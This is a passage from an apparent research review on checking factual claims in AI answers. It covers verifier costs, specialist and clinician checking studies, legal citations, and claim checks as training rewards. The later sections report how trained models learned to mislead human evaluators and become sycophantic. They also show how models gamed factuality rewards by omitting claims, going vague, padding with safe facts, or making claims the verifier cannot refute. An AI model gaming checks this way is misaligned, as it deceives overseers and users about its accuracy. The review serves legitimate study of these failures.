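The same idea can reduce the cost of checking a single answer. For the answer with three false claims among 30, a cheap checker at 1.6 cents per claim could screen every claim for $0.48. If it flags eight claims, including two of the false ones, checking those eight with DeepFact at $1.16 each brings the total to $9.76, compared with $34.80 for checking all 30 with DeepFact. Eight claims chosen at random would include fewer than one false claim on average. But the third false claim would remain in the answer, because the cheap checker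 didn't flag it for DeepFact to check.

How well this works depends on the screening, and a model's own confidence is an unreliable guide. In one test of EAVer, Zheng and colleagues found that its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. They suggest that claims about obscure subjects contain unusual names, which make the right page easier to find. Searches on familiar subjects can be more confusing. A search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, for example, may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. A checker that searched only for low-confidence claims would have skipped the medium-confidence claims, which had the highest error rate, and the high-confidence claims, about 15% of which also got wrong verdicts.

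Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate for all three systems they studied. They suggest that this is because basic facts, such as nationality and profession, come first and appear more often in training data, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Someone who checks only the first ten claims will therefore probably overestimate an answer's accuracy.

A sample of risky claims can't be used directly to estimate precision, because it has a higher error rate than the whole answer. In the DeepFact set, 27% of the claims that the researchers had not deliberately falsified were unsupported, but this isn't the reports' error rate, because the sampling favoured doubtful claims.

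To get a list of errors and a fair estimate, the checker can examine every flagged claim and a random sample of the rest. In the example, the checker could examine all eight flagged claims and 11 of the other 22. Each unflagged claim has a one-in-two chance of selection, so any error among the 11 counts twice. The estimate is four false claims if the sample includes the third false claim, and two if it doesn't. These estimates average to the correct number, three, but the checker has only an even chance of finding the third false claim.

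## Checking expert-level answers

Most of the evidence on these rating methods so far comes from biographies, news and other subjects that an educated person can look up. Specialist claims are harder to check for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Few people know enough to judge the claims. The support for a claim may be deep inside one paper or spread across several. Sometimes researchers have not settled the question, so even someone who had read everything could not give a clear verdict.

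### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues, whose DeepFact checker appeared in the cost comparison, also tested people. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management who had all published in their field as first author. Each student wrote six research questions, which three deep research systems answered. The student then picked one report from each system that they felt confident about checking. The main test covers 15 reports, so at three per student it appears to rest on only five specialists.

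The researchers took about 40 sentences from each report, favouring important and doubtful ones. The specialists labelled each sentence supported, contradictory or inconclusive, judging it against the scientific literature in general, not just the source the report cited. They judged whole sentences because splitting them can introduce mistakes, and a sentence failed if any detail was faulty.

The researchers hid 143 items with known answers among the 621 sentences. Of these, 23 were genuine sentences that made a narrow claim and cited a source that clearly backed it. The other 120 were genuine sentences that the researchers had made wrong by imitating mistakes that deep research systems make. The table gives three examples.

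| Kind of mistake | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Credits two findings about antibiotic resistance to the right papers | Swaps the two papers |
| Analysing evidence | About one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria | One per 300 |
| Generalizing | Persistence is among the factors linked to better listening scores in language learners | Persistence is the main factor |

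Planting errors makes it easier to build a test in a specialist field. Certifying that a sentence is true requires knowledge of the literature, but a researcher who plants an error only has to be sure that the change made the sentence wrong. About a month after the checking ended, the specialists looked at the known-answer items again and agreed with 99.3% of the labels. They knew by then how the researchers had made the items, so this was not an independent check, but such high agreement makes it unlikely that many labels were wrong.

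The specialists had reason to work carefully, since they had chosen the topics and the reports, knew about the hidden test items, and had to pass them to receive full pay.

### What a score of 60.8% means

The specialists labelled 87 of the 143 known-answer items correctly, or 60.8%. This figure is hard to interpret by itself because it combines how well they caught errors with how well they accepted correct sentences. Labelling every item unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the items were wrong. That comparison is a little unfair to the specialists, who did not know the mix and were working through ordinary sentences that were mostly sound.

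The figure still puts limits on how many planted errors the specialists missed. They made 56 mistakes. At most 23 of these were wrongly rejected supported sentences, since there were only 23 such sentences, so between 33 and 56 were planted errors that they passed. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. The true share is probably towards the top of that range, since specialists are unlikely to have rejected all the sentences chosen for being clearly supported.

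This calculation treats "contradictory" and "inconclusive" as the same verdict. Huang and colleagues merge the two labels when they score automatic checkers, and they describe the known-answer items only as supported or unsupported, so they probably scored people the same way. If they required the exact label, some of the 56 mistakes could be cases where a specialist saw that a claim was unsupported but chose the wrong one of the two labels, and the share missed would be lower.

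The same specialists could score much higher on ordinary sentences, because only 27% of those in the test were unsupported. If they accepted every supported sentence and the errors were equally hard to spot, they would miss 47% of the errors but still label about 87% of the sentences correctly. Missed errors and false alarms therefore need separate figures, as they do for automatic verifiers, but 23 supported items are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

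Planted errors may also be harder or easier to find than natural ones. A checker has to open both papers to notice that two citations were swapped, while anyone in the field might notice an implausible number. With so few specialists, one careless or unusually thorough person could change the result by several points.

Nobody in the study rated a whole report, so the study doesn't show that whole-report rating works better than checking each claim. A specialist who reads hundreds of sentences and gives one score has less time for each sentence and would probably miss more errors. Testing this would require giving the same altered reports to a second group and asking them only for an overall rating.

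A pilot study helps explain why specialists struggled. When the researchers' own annotators checked reports on language models, they were slower and made more mistakes on branches of the subject next to their own. Second opinions were of limited help because annotators who knew the topic less well tended to defer to the one who knew it best, which raised agreement without necessarily improving the labels. Annotators also lost focus over long sessions.

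### Judging an agent's evidence instead of starting alone

The specialists did much better when they had an AI agent's evidence to assess. In each of three further rounds, an agent checked the same sentences and gave a verdict with its reasons. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, the specialist compared the case for each and decided whether to change the label. The researchers warned the specialists that both the agents and the human labels contained mistakes, but did not say how good each agent was.

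The first audit used SmolAgents, a general research agent, and raised accuracy on the known-answer items from 60.8% to 80.4%. The second used the DeepFact agent running on GPT-4.1 and raised accuracy to about 85%. The third used the same agent running on GPT-5 and raised it to 90.9%. Only 13 items then had the wrong label, so at most 11% of the planted errors remained undetected.

The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these counts:

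| Specialist's first label | Agent's verdict | Items | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues report that a wrong agent misled the specialists in 2.8% of cases, or 4 of 143 items. But the specialists could have been misled only on the 23 items where they were initially right and the agent was wrong, so the rate among those items is 17%. That is still a good record, since they also accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they should have accepted. However, the 17% comes from only 23 items, and a more persuasive agent might mislead specialists more often when it is wrong.

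The procedure's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that the audit corrected none of the items that both the specialist and the agent had mislabelled. A sentence that both accept is never disputed, so adding a second agent that makes different mistakes may be more useful than carefully rereading the first agent's verdicts.

The study also had no group of specialists who rechecked their labels without an agent, so some of the 30-point gain may come from their seeing the same sentences up to four times.

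Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. When the researchers replayed the decisions as if the specialists had reviewed only a random half of the disputes in each round, final accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 90.9% for the full audit. Reviewing three-quarters of the disputes gave 89.5%.

Earlier datasets that relied on unaided specialists raise similar doubts. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 484 experts from 32 fields write questions from their own work and judge the answers sentence by sentence. The researchers considered using smaller claims, but this would have cost considerably more. The experts called just over half of the sentences "definitely correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the experts may have hesitated to use that label because it is hard to be sure of a fact in a short time. The researchers relabelled samples in two fields they knew and,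 for most kinds of label, agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time, but the study included no items with known answers.

When Huang and colleagues ran the DeepFact agent on 200 of these sentences, half labelled "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect", it disagreed with the experts on 90. Fourteen of the 90 were not checkable statements. Other experts then judged 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28. These experts could use search engines and language models, which may have led them to the agent's sources, and nobody rechecked the sentences on which the agent and the original experts agreed. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a single expert's quick label as the correct answer.

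### Why search snippets are not enough

Huang and colleagues revised the labels, then used them to compare automatic checkers. The table gives each checker's accuracy on all 621 sentences, with "contradictory" and "inconclusive" merged into "unsupported". The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted |
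|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | about 21% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | about 35% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 18% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | about 37% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 71% |
| DeepFact with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 21% |
| DeepFact with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 18% |

The first four are claim-checking pipelines designed for general facts. About 59% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have been about as accurate as the best of these pipelines. They failed mainly by rejecting supported sentences. SAFE accepted no more unsupported sentences than DeepFact did, but it rejected about six in ten of the supported ones.

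These pipelines judge a claim from search snippets, the few lines of a page that a search engine displays. That works for a year of death, which a snippet probably states. But the support for a statement about a research method may be in a results table, a description of the sampling, or two papers that have to be read together. A checker limited to snippets then finds no support and rejects the claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, had the opposite problem and seems to have accepted sentences when it found a document on roughly the right topic.

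The DeepFact agent first reads the whole report to work out what the sentence it is checking means. It then runs several searches, summarizes the documents it finds, and goes back to each document with questions about details the summary may have left out. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict. Going back to the documents probably matters because errors in expert writing often concern a detail, such as which dataset a result came from.

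Part of the gap comes from how the researchers converted claim scores into sentence scores. The older pipelines split each sentence into atomic claims, and a sentence failed if any of its claims failed. Each added claim was therefore another chance for a false alarm, as in the earlier test of split sentences. The low accuracy doesn't show that judging small claims is a mistake.

Splitting sentences into claims could have helped the DeepFact agent in at least one case. A report described several sets of test questions as requiring multiple steps of reasoning, but one of them, Natural Questions, mostly asks for single facts. The agent accepted the sentence after confirming that the cited paper used these sets. A list of claims would have had a separate entry for the kind of questions in Natural Questions.

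The comparison also favours DeepFact because two versions of its agent took part in the second and third audits. Every time a specialist accepted one of the agent's arguments, the label moved towards the agent's verdict. The known-answer items don't have this problem because their labels were fixed from the start, and no other checker beat DeepFact on them. DeepFact's lead is therefore probably real, but the exact size of that lead on the other 478 sentences is uncertain.

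### Evidence that lies in several papers

A checker can fail even on settled questions if it reads too little. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 718 one-sentence claims from expert-maintained databases, on matters such as whether one protein activates another or whether an object is really a planet. They inferred the correct labels from the curators' records. Using these claims avoids most of the difficulty of open questions, but a checker still has to find and combine evidence.

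For each of 406 of the claims, all from molecular biology, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract that an expert had picked as the reference. Its verdicts matched the database 60.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% when it was given five abstracts from an ordinary search. In both cases the model called too many claims false, apparently because it took a lack of support in a few abstracts as evidence against the claim.

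Ai and colleagues then built an agent, ProClaim, that keeps its evidence in a file outside the model's working text. Each entry records a fact, the paper it came from, and whether it counts for or against the claim. The agent reads the file before choosing its next search, and a small trained model estimates whether there is enough evidence. ProClaim matched the database on about 78% of the same 406 claims.

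Reading more explained only part of the improvement. On a sample of 200 claims from all the fields, the researchers gave Sonnet the papers that ProClaim had found, in different forms. Sonnet was right on 65% of the claims when it read the abstracts, 70% when it read the full text where available, and 77% when it read the extracted facts. Picking out the relevant facts before judging evidently helps, even when the model could have read the full text.

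General-purpose agents did almost as well overall. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each matched the database on 68% of claims, compared with 73% for ProClaim, and both beat it on two of the three biology databases. The largest gap was in nuclear physics, where ProClaim was right on 52% of claims and Claude Code on 22%. Most of Claude Code's shortfall came from answering "uncertain", which it did for 65% of those claims. When it gave a verdict, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 81% for ProClaim. The scoring counts "uncertain" as a failure, but that answer is much less harmful than a wrong verdict to someone deciding whether to rely on a report.

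These figures may understate what current systems can do. The researchers switched off Sonnet's extended reasoning, stronger models have since appeared, and three of the five databases excluded claims that a model could already answer from memory. But each claim was a clear sentence with a known answer, which a checker can't expect from a deep research report.

### Clinicians checking patient records

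Checking a hospital summary requires medical training but not a literature search, because the evidence is in the patient's file. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the claim-repair method of the same name described earlier, used summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients. For each stay, the treating clinicians wrote one summary and a language model wrote another. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours comparing 13,290 statements with the patients' notes. Three clinicians judged each statement, so each verdict took about two and a half minutes.

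The clinicians chose between supported, not supported and not addressed. They agreed more often on atomic claims than on sentences.

| Summary written by | Agreement on atomic claims | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Clinicians | 73.3% | 66.6% |

Agreement was lower for the clinicians' summaries partly because the clinicians knew things that were not in the available notes, for instance from talking to the patient. Also, almost 20% of the sentences in these summaries were fragments, instructions or questions that could not be true or false. Rewriting the summaries as atomic claims reduced that share to 0.4%.

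Overall agreement was again high, but the clinicians agreed much less about errors. Among atomic claims from the model's summaries that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement was only 34%. If the study counted agreement by pairs, a two-to-one split scores 33%, because one of the three pairs agrees. The 34% would then suggest that all three clinicians seldom marked the same claim as unsupported. Excluding the claims that everyone accepted is bound to lower the figure, but agreement on those claims is the least informative.

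The automatic checker in the study used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. On model-written summaries, it matched the final human labels for 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues conclude that the checker outperforms the average clinician, but they measure its agreement with a majority label and the clinicians' agreement with one another. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician's label. A fairer test would score each clinician against a majority of the others.

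Even splitting the text into claims required medical knowledge. One summary listed several tests, including scans and a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of various conditions. The splitter turned part of this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. A heart ultrasound can't show whether someone has such an infection, but a reader without medical training might not notice the mistake.

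Models can judge medical claims fairly well when they have the right reference. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts decided whether references supported 200 claims from model-written clinical guidelines. GPT-4.1's agreement with their majority vote, corrected for chance, was 0.79. The comparison did not test whether other studies contradict the claims.

References often don't fully support the claims they accompany. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. A model judge found that the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims, depending on which model was tested. Many of the other claims had partial support. In these cases, the quotation commonly backs one part of a sentence, such as a drug's benefit, but not a detail the model has added, such as a dose. A busy reader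 could easily miss the addition, but splitting the sentence into separate claims would expose it.

### Legal citations and closed databases

In law, a checker may be unable to open the document it needs, even when that document has been identified. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real American court briefs. They invented citations, attached the wrong case name, changed page numbers, altered quotations and misstated what a court had decided. They also included statements that language models had written about court decisions. Agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions.

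| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without the search agent | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with the search agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

About six in ten of the GPT-5 agent's warnings were false alarms, but it found more errors than Claude Code. Claude Code, running on a 2026 model, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer about to file a brief might prefer the GPT-5 agent, since dismissing a false alarm takes minutes and a court can penalize the lawyer for citing an invented case. A clerk screening hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude Code because it would leave fewer false alarms to dismiss.

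Some of the mistakes come from a lack of access to sources. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, flagged 65.9% of these as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed some of the others elsewhere on the web. Wrong page numbers were the hardest error for the GPT-5 agent to find. It caught only 52.8% of them, compared with 95.2% of altered quotations. The official page numbers for many cases are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access, so greater legal skill in the model would not solve this problem.

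Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. The agents also found more than ten real errors in the original briefs, which lawyers had written before chatbots existed.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim can fail even when its citation is real, because a decision's authority depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the type of court and the status of the source. If a brief accurately quotes a decision that a higher court has since overturned, the quotation and the citation both pass, but the decision no longer supports the argument. CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. A useful claim list for a legal answer would therefore include the claim that the case still applies in this court, even though the answer may not state it.

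### Questions that the literature has not settled

Some specialist claims have no firm verdict, or have one that changes. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people labelled using paper abstracts, includes the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract in the dataset supports this claim, but when Huang and colleagues examined cases where their agent disagreed with the dataset, they found newer research with longer follow-up that reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The older study may still have been right about short-term events. A verdict on such a claim should therefore include a date and specify the outcome it covers.

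Other claims are stronger than research can support. One report called reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The specialist found reviews that praised the method but little research comparing it directly with the alternatives, and marked the claim inconclusive. The writer only needs to soften the wording, since a claim that the evidence is mixed could itself pass the check.

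Experts sometimes disagree for reasons other than unsettled science. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed physicians' judgements of whether chatbot answers met particular criteria, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the patient's question raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should express uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently.

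These were judgments of whole answers against a criterion, so judgments of individual claims might behave differently, and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, the result suggests that when experts disagree about a medical claim, a quick first step is to check whether they were assuming the same patient. A claim that a drug is safe may be true for a healthy adult and false in pregnancy, and if the patient isn't specified, searching the literature further won't resolve the dispute.

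Claims that combine several findings are particularly hard to settle. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses data, reads papers and writes scientific reports. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by searching the literature or running their own analyses, without seeing the sources or code behind each statement. They upheld 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) of those that interpreted the two together. The last figure is imprecise because the sample is small, and the system's developers organized the test. But a report's new claims come from its interpretations, and there may be no existing paper to check them against.

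For such claims, the checker has to do research instead of looking for a source. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells respond to radiation by comparing the genes Kosmos had singled out with randomly chosen genes. If random genes predict the outcome about as well, the proposed link may be real but reveals little about that gene in particular. One gene, CDO1, stood out from the random genes, while the results for the other hypotheses were mixed. A literature search could have shown that each hypothesis was plausible, but not which was right.

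## Using claim checks to train models

Mistakes in rating do more harm in training than in evaluation. A wrong verdict makes one evaluation score slightly wrong, but training teaches the model to do more of whatever raises its score, even if its answers don't improve.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each one gets a reward. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If a rater misses the same error in every answer, the same answers still score above average. But if the rater misses it mainly in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, training pushes the model towards assertiveness. A verifier whose average score is accurate can cause the same problem, because missed errors and false alarms that cancel out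 over a dataset still give individual answers the wrong reward.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if the model's answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward before training than its other answers. The same reasoning should apply to a confident tone.

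### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes answers better or only more convincing. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that counted as correct if it passed all the tests for the problem (34 on average).

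The experiments trained small models that are now several generations old. The reading task used two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. For programming, the model got a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

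People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer was written before or after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
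|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong after training, which is worse than guessing between the two options. The trained model invented more believable evidence for wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests.

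For comparison, the researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. Their approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the other rewards.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code for the reading experiments cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passages. A model trained this way can improve its argument but usually has no way to find the right answer.

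They reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

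Wen and colleagues replied, in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. On that reading, the study is good evidence about training on ratings from people who can't check the answer, but weaker evidence about preference training in general. In the rerun, which also used ratings of whole answers, training improved accuracy once the source was available.

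### Rewarding parts of an answer

If a standard reward model gives the Curie answer a low score, the score doesn't identify the year of death as the problem. Training can isolate that error only by comparing many answers.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave separate rewards for parts of an answer. Crowdworkers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information in answers to questions that came with source passages. The researchers trained a reward model for each of these three kinds of problem. One scores each clause for relevance and repetition, another scores each sentence for factual errors, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness.

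The reward after each token *t* is

r(t) = Σ w × R − β log(P(t) / P₀(t)).

The sum covers every clause, sentence or answer that ends at that token. R is the reward model's score for each one, and w is the weight for that kind of problem. P(t) and P₀(t) are the probabilities that the current model and the original model give the token, so the last term discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

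The factual reward model gives +1 to a sentence without errors and −1 to one with an error, and these scores are multiplied by a weight of 0.5. If the model judged the Curie answer correctly, the weighted reward would be +0.5 after each of the first two sentences and −0.5 after "She died in 1935." Training would then directly favor changing the last sentence and keeping the others.

More recent methods check smaller units but often return to a single number. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to extract an answer's claims and check them against web searches. If F of the T claims are supported, the reward is

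F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights λ and μ.

The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, using GRPO after a first round of training on example answers. Every answer the model writes during training must be checked, so they cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, average precision across six sets of questions rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. A model judge chose the new answers over the old ones 54.4% of the time. No people checked these results, and the researchers used a version of VeriScore for both training and testing, so some of the gain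 may reflect VeriScore's biases.

GRPO applies this single reward to the whole answer, so true claims in a below-average answer become less likely along with the false ones. *BALTO* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by penalizing the tokens that state something false, rewarding those that state something true, and balancing the penalties and rewards within each answer. In the Curie answer, the penalty would apply to the incorrect year but not to the Nobel Prizes.

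### The same model trained on both kinds of rating

At least two studies have each trained one starting model in two ways, on whole-answer ratings and on finer checks. Wu, Hu and colleagues did this with human feedback and a small model, T5-large. The same crowdworkers marked errors for the finer feedback and compared pairs of answers for the whole-answer ratings. Each task took about six minutes per question.

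Human evaluators found fewer factual errors in answers from the model trained on marked errors than in answers from the model trained on preferences. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. Overall, they preferred its answers in 61 of 200 cases and the other model's in 49, a difference that could be due to chance.

One likely reason for the gain in factuality is that preferences were harder to predict than factual errors. The preference reward model chose the answer people preferred only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The factual reward model correctly classified 77.8% of sentences. But the checks covered sentences instead of atomic claims, and the crowdworkers could see the source passages.

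In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared three automatic ratings as rewards for training two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The first was a language model's score from 0 to 10 for overall quality. The second was VeriScore's claim-by-claim check. For the third, a model compared the whole answer with retrieved documents and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

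The table shows the share of unsupported claims in long answers and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges how helpful answers are.

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B unsupported claims | Qwen3-8B win rate | Qwen3-4B unsupported claims | Qwen3-4B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 54.7% | 66.2% | 41.7% |
| Overall quality score | 65.4% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 42.3% |
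| Claim-by-claim check | 40.6% | 42.2% | 46.9% | 38.4% |
| Whole-answer fact check | 37.5% | 53.9% | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Training on overall quality made the answers slightly less accurate, while training on claim-by-claim checks made them much more accurate but less helpful. The whole-answer fact check produced the most accurate answers and reduced helpfulness little or not at all, even though it gives each answer a single yes/no rating. As in the rerun of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rater's access to sources seems to matter more than whether the rater splits the answer into claims.

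However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting answers into claims, because VeriScore required evidence for each claim, whereas the whole-answer check counted only contradictions. When the researchers changed the claim-by-claim reward to count only contradictions, the model's answers became less relevant and its win rate still fell.

The gains may also depend on training details. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models separately with the claim-by-claim reward and the whole-answer fact check. They measured an F1 score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but Qwen3-8B stayed within half a point of its original 65.6, and Qwen3-4B got slightly worse.

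A model that only removes claims may gain little on this measure. That doesn't fully explain the result, because Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's biographies kept nearly all their correct claims. Luo and colleagues were also testing a rival method of their own, which raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6. It teaches a model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to leave unreliable material out of the answer.

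No study appears to have trained a current model on human verdicts on atomic claims and compared it with one trained on human preferences. A good experiment would train three copies of the same model, each on ratings of the same answers from a different group of raters with the same budget. One group would judge whole answers without looking anything up, another would judge whole answers after consulting sources, and a third would check each claim against sources. Fact-checkers who had not supplied any training ratings would then count false claims and important omissions in the models' new answers, and ordinary readers would try to find the errors. Comparing the first two models would show how much looking things up helps, and comparing the last two would show how much splitting answers into claims helps.

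### How a model can exploit claim checks

A reward based on precision encourages a model to leave things out. With only the F/(T + 1) part of the reward, the Curie answer gets 8/10, or 0.80. Correcting the year of death raises the score to 9/10, or 0.90, while deleting the last sentence raises it to 8/9, or about 0.89, so the model can get almost the full benefit without learning when Curie died.

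Deleting details is often the easier option, because models tend to start with the facts they state most reliably. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can state reliably. Early mistakes did not explain the decline, because inserting an error in the first sentence left the rest of the biography about as accurate as it was without the error.

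The incentive to make fewer claims is stronger when any error reduces the reward to zero, since every extra claim is another chance to fail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested this kind of reward on Qwen3-4B. They also tried rewarding the model for covering a checklist of key points that other models had written for each question.

| Training reward | Answers with no unsupported claims | Checklist coverage (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
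|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of error-free answers, but the answers left out more of what the questions called for. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved both accuracy and coverage, but with less than half the gain in accuracy that came from rewarding support alone. The training rewards and these results came from the same judging instructions, so independent raters might find smaller gains.

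In early runs with a second model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short answers. Even with this penalty, rewarding support alone cut that model's claims from 19.4 to 8.6 per answer. A minimum length prevents one-line answers but doesn't ensure that an answer covers the important points.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found the same problem with their whole-answer fact check when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. A stronger penalty kept the answers informative. Shorter answers aren't always worse, though. After this training, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but most of the removed claims were wrong, and the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

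A model can also raise its score by making its claims vaguer. "Marie Curie died in the 1930s" passes a check that "Marie Curie died in 1935" fails. Chen, Asai and colleagues noticed that training on VeriScore produced more general, superficial answers. A vaguer claim is sometimes the honest choice, when the model can't reliably give the year. But a reward that counts vague and specific correct claims equally gives no extra credit for the exact year when the model can give it.

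A model can also raise its precision by padding answers with safe facts, without correcting any errors. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed their reward for relevance, answers grew from about 102 to 179 tokens because the model copied large amounts of text from the source passages. The factual reward did not discourage this because the copied text was accurate.

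Finally, a model may make claims that the verifier cannot refute. A reward that penalizes only contradictions does not penalize an invented story about Curie's childhood if no retrieved document mentions it. There is no clear sign that Qwen3 did this on a large scale, since the share of unsupported claims still fell in the final test, which required evidence for each claim. Requiring evidence during training would penalize such inventions, but also true claims that the documents omit. The risk is probably greater in specialist subjects, where even the best DeepFact checker accepted about 18% of unsupported sentences.

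### Why keep a rating of the whole answer?

Claim checks don't measure whether an answer addresses the question, so several teams combine them with a whole-answer rating. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested what each part of their reward contributed.

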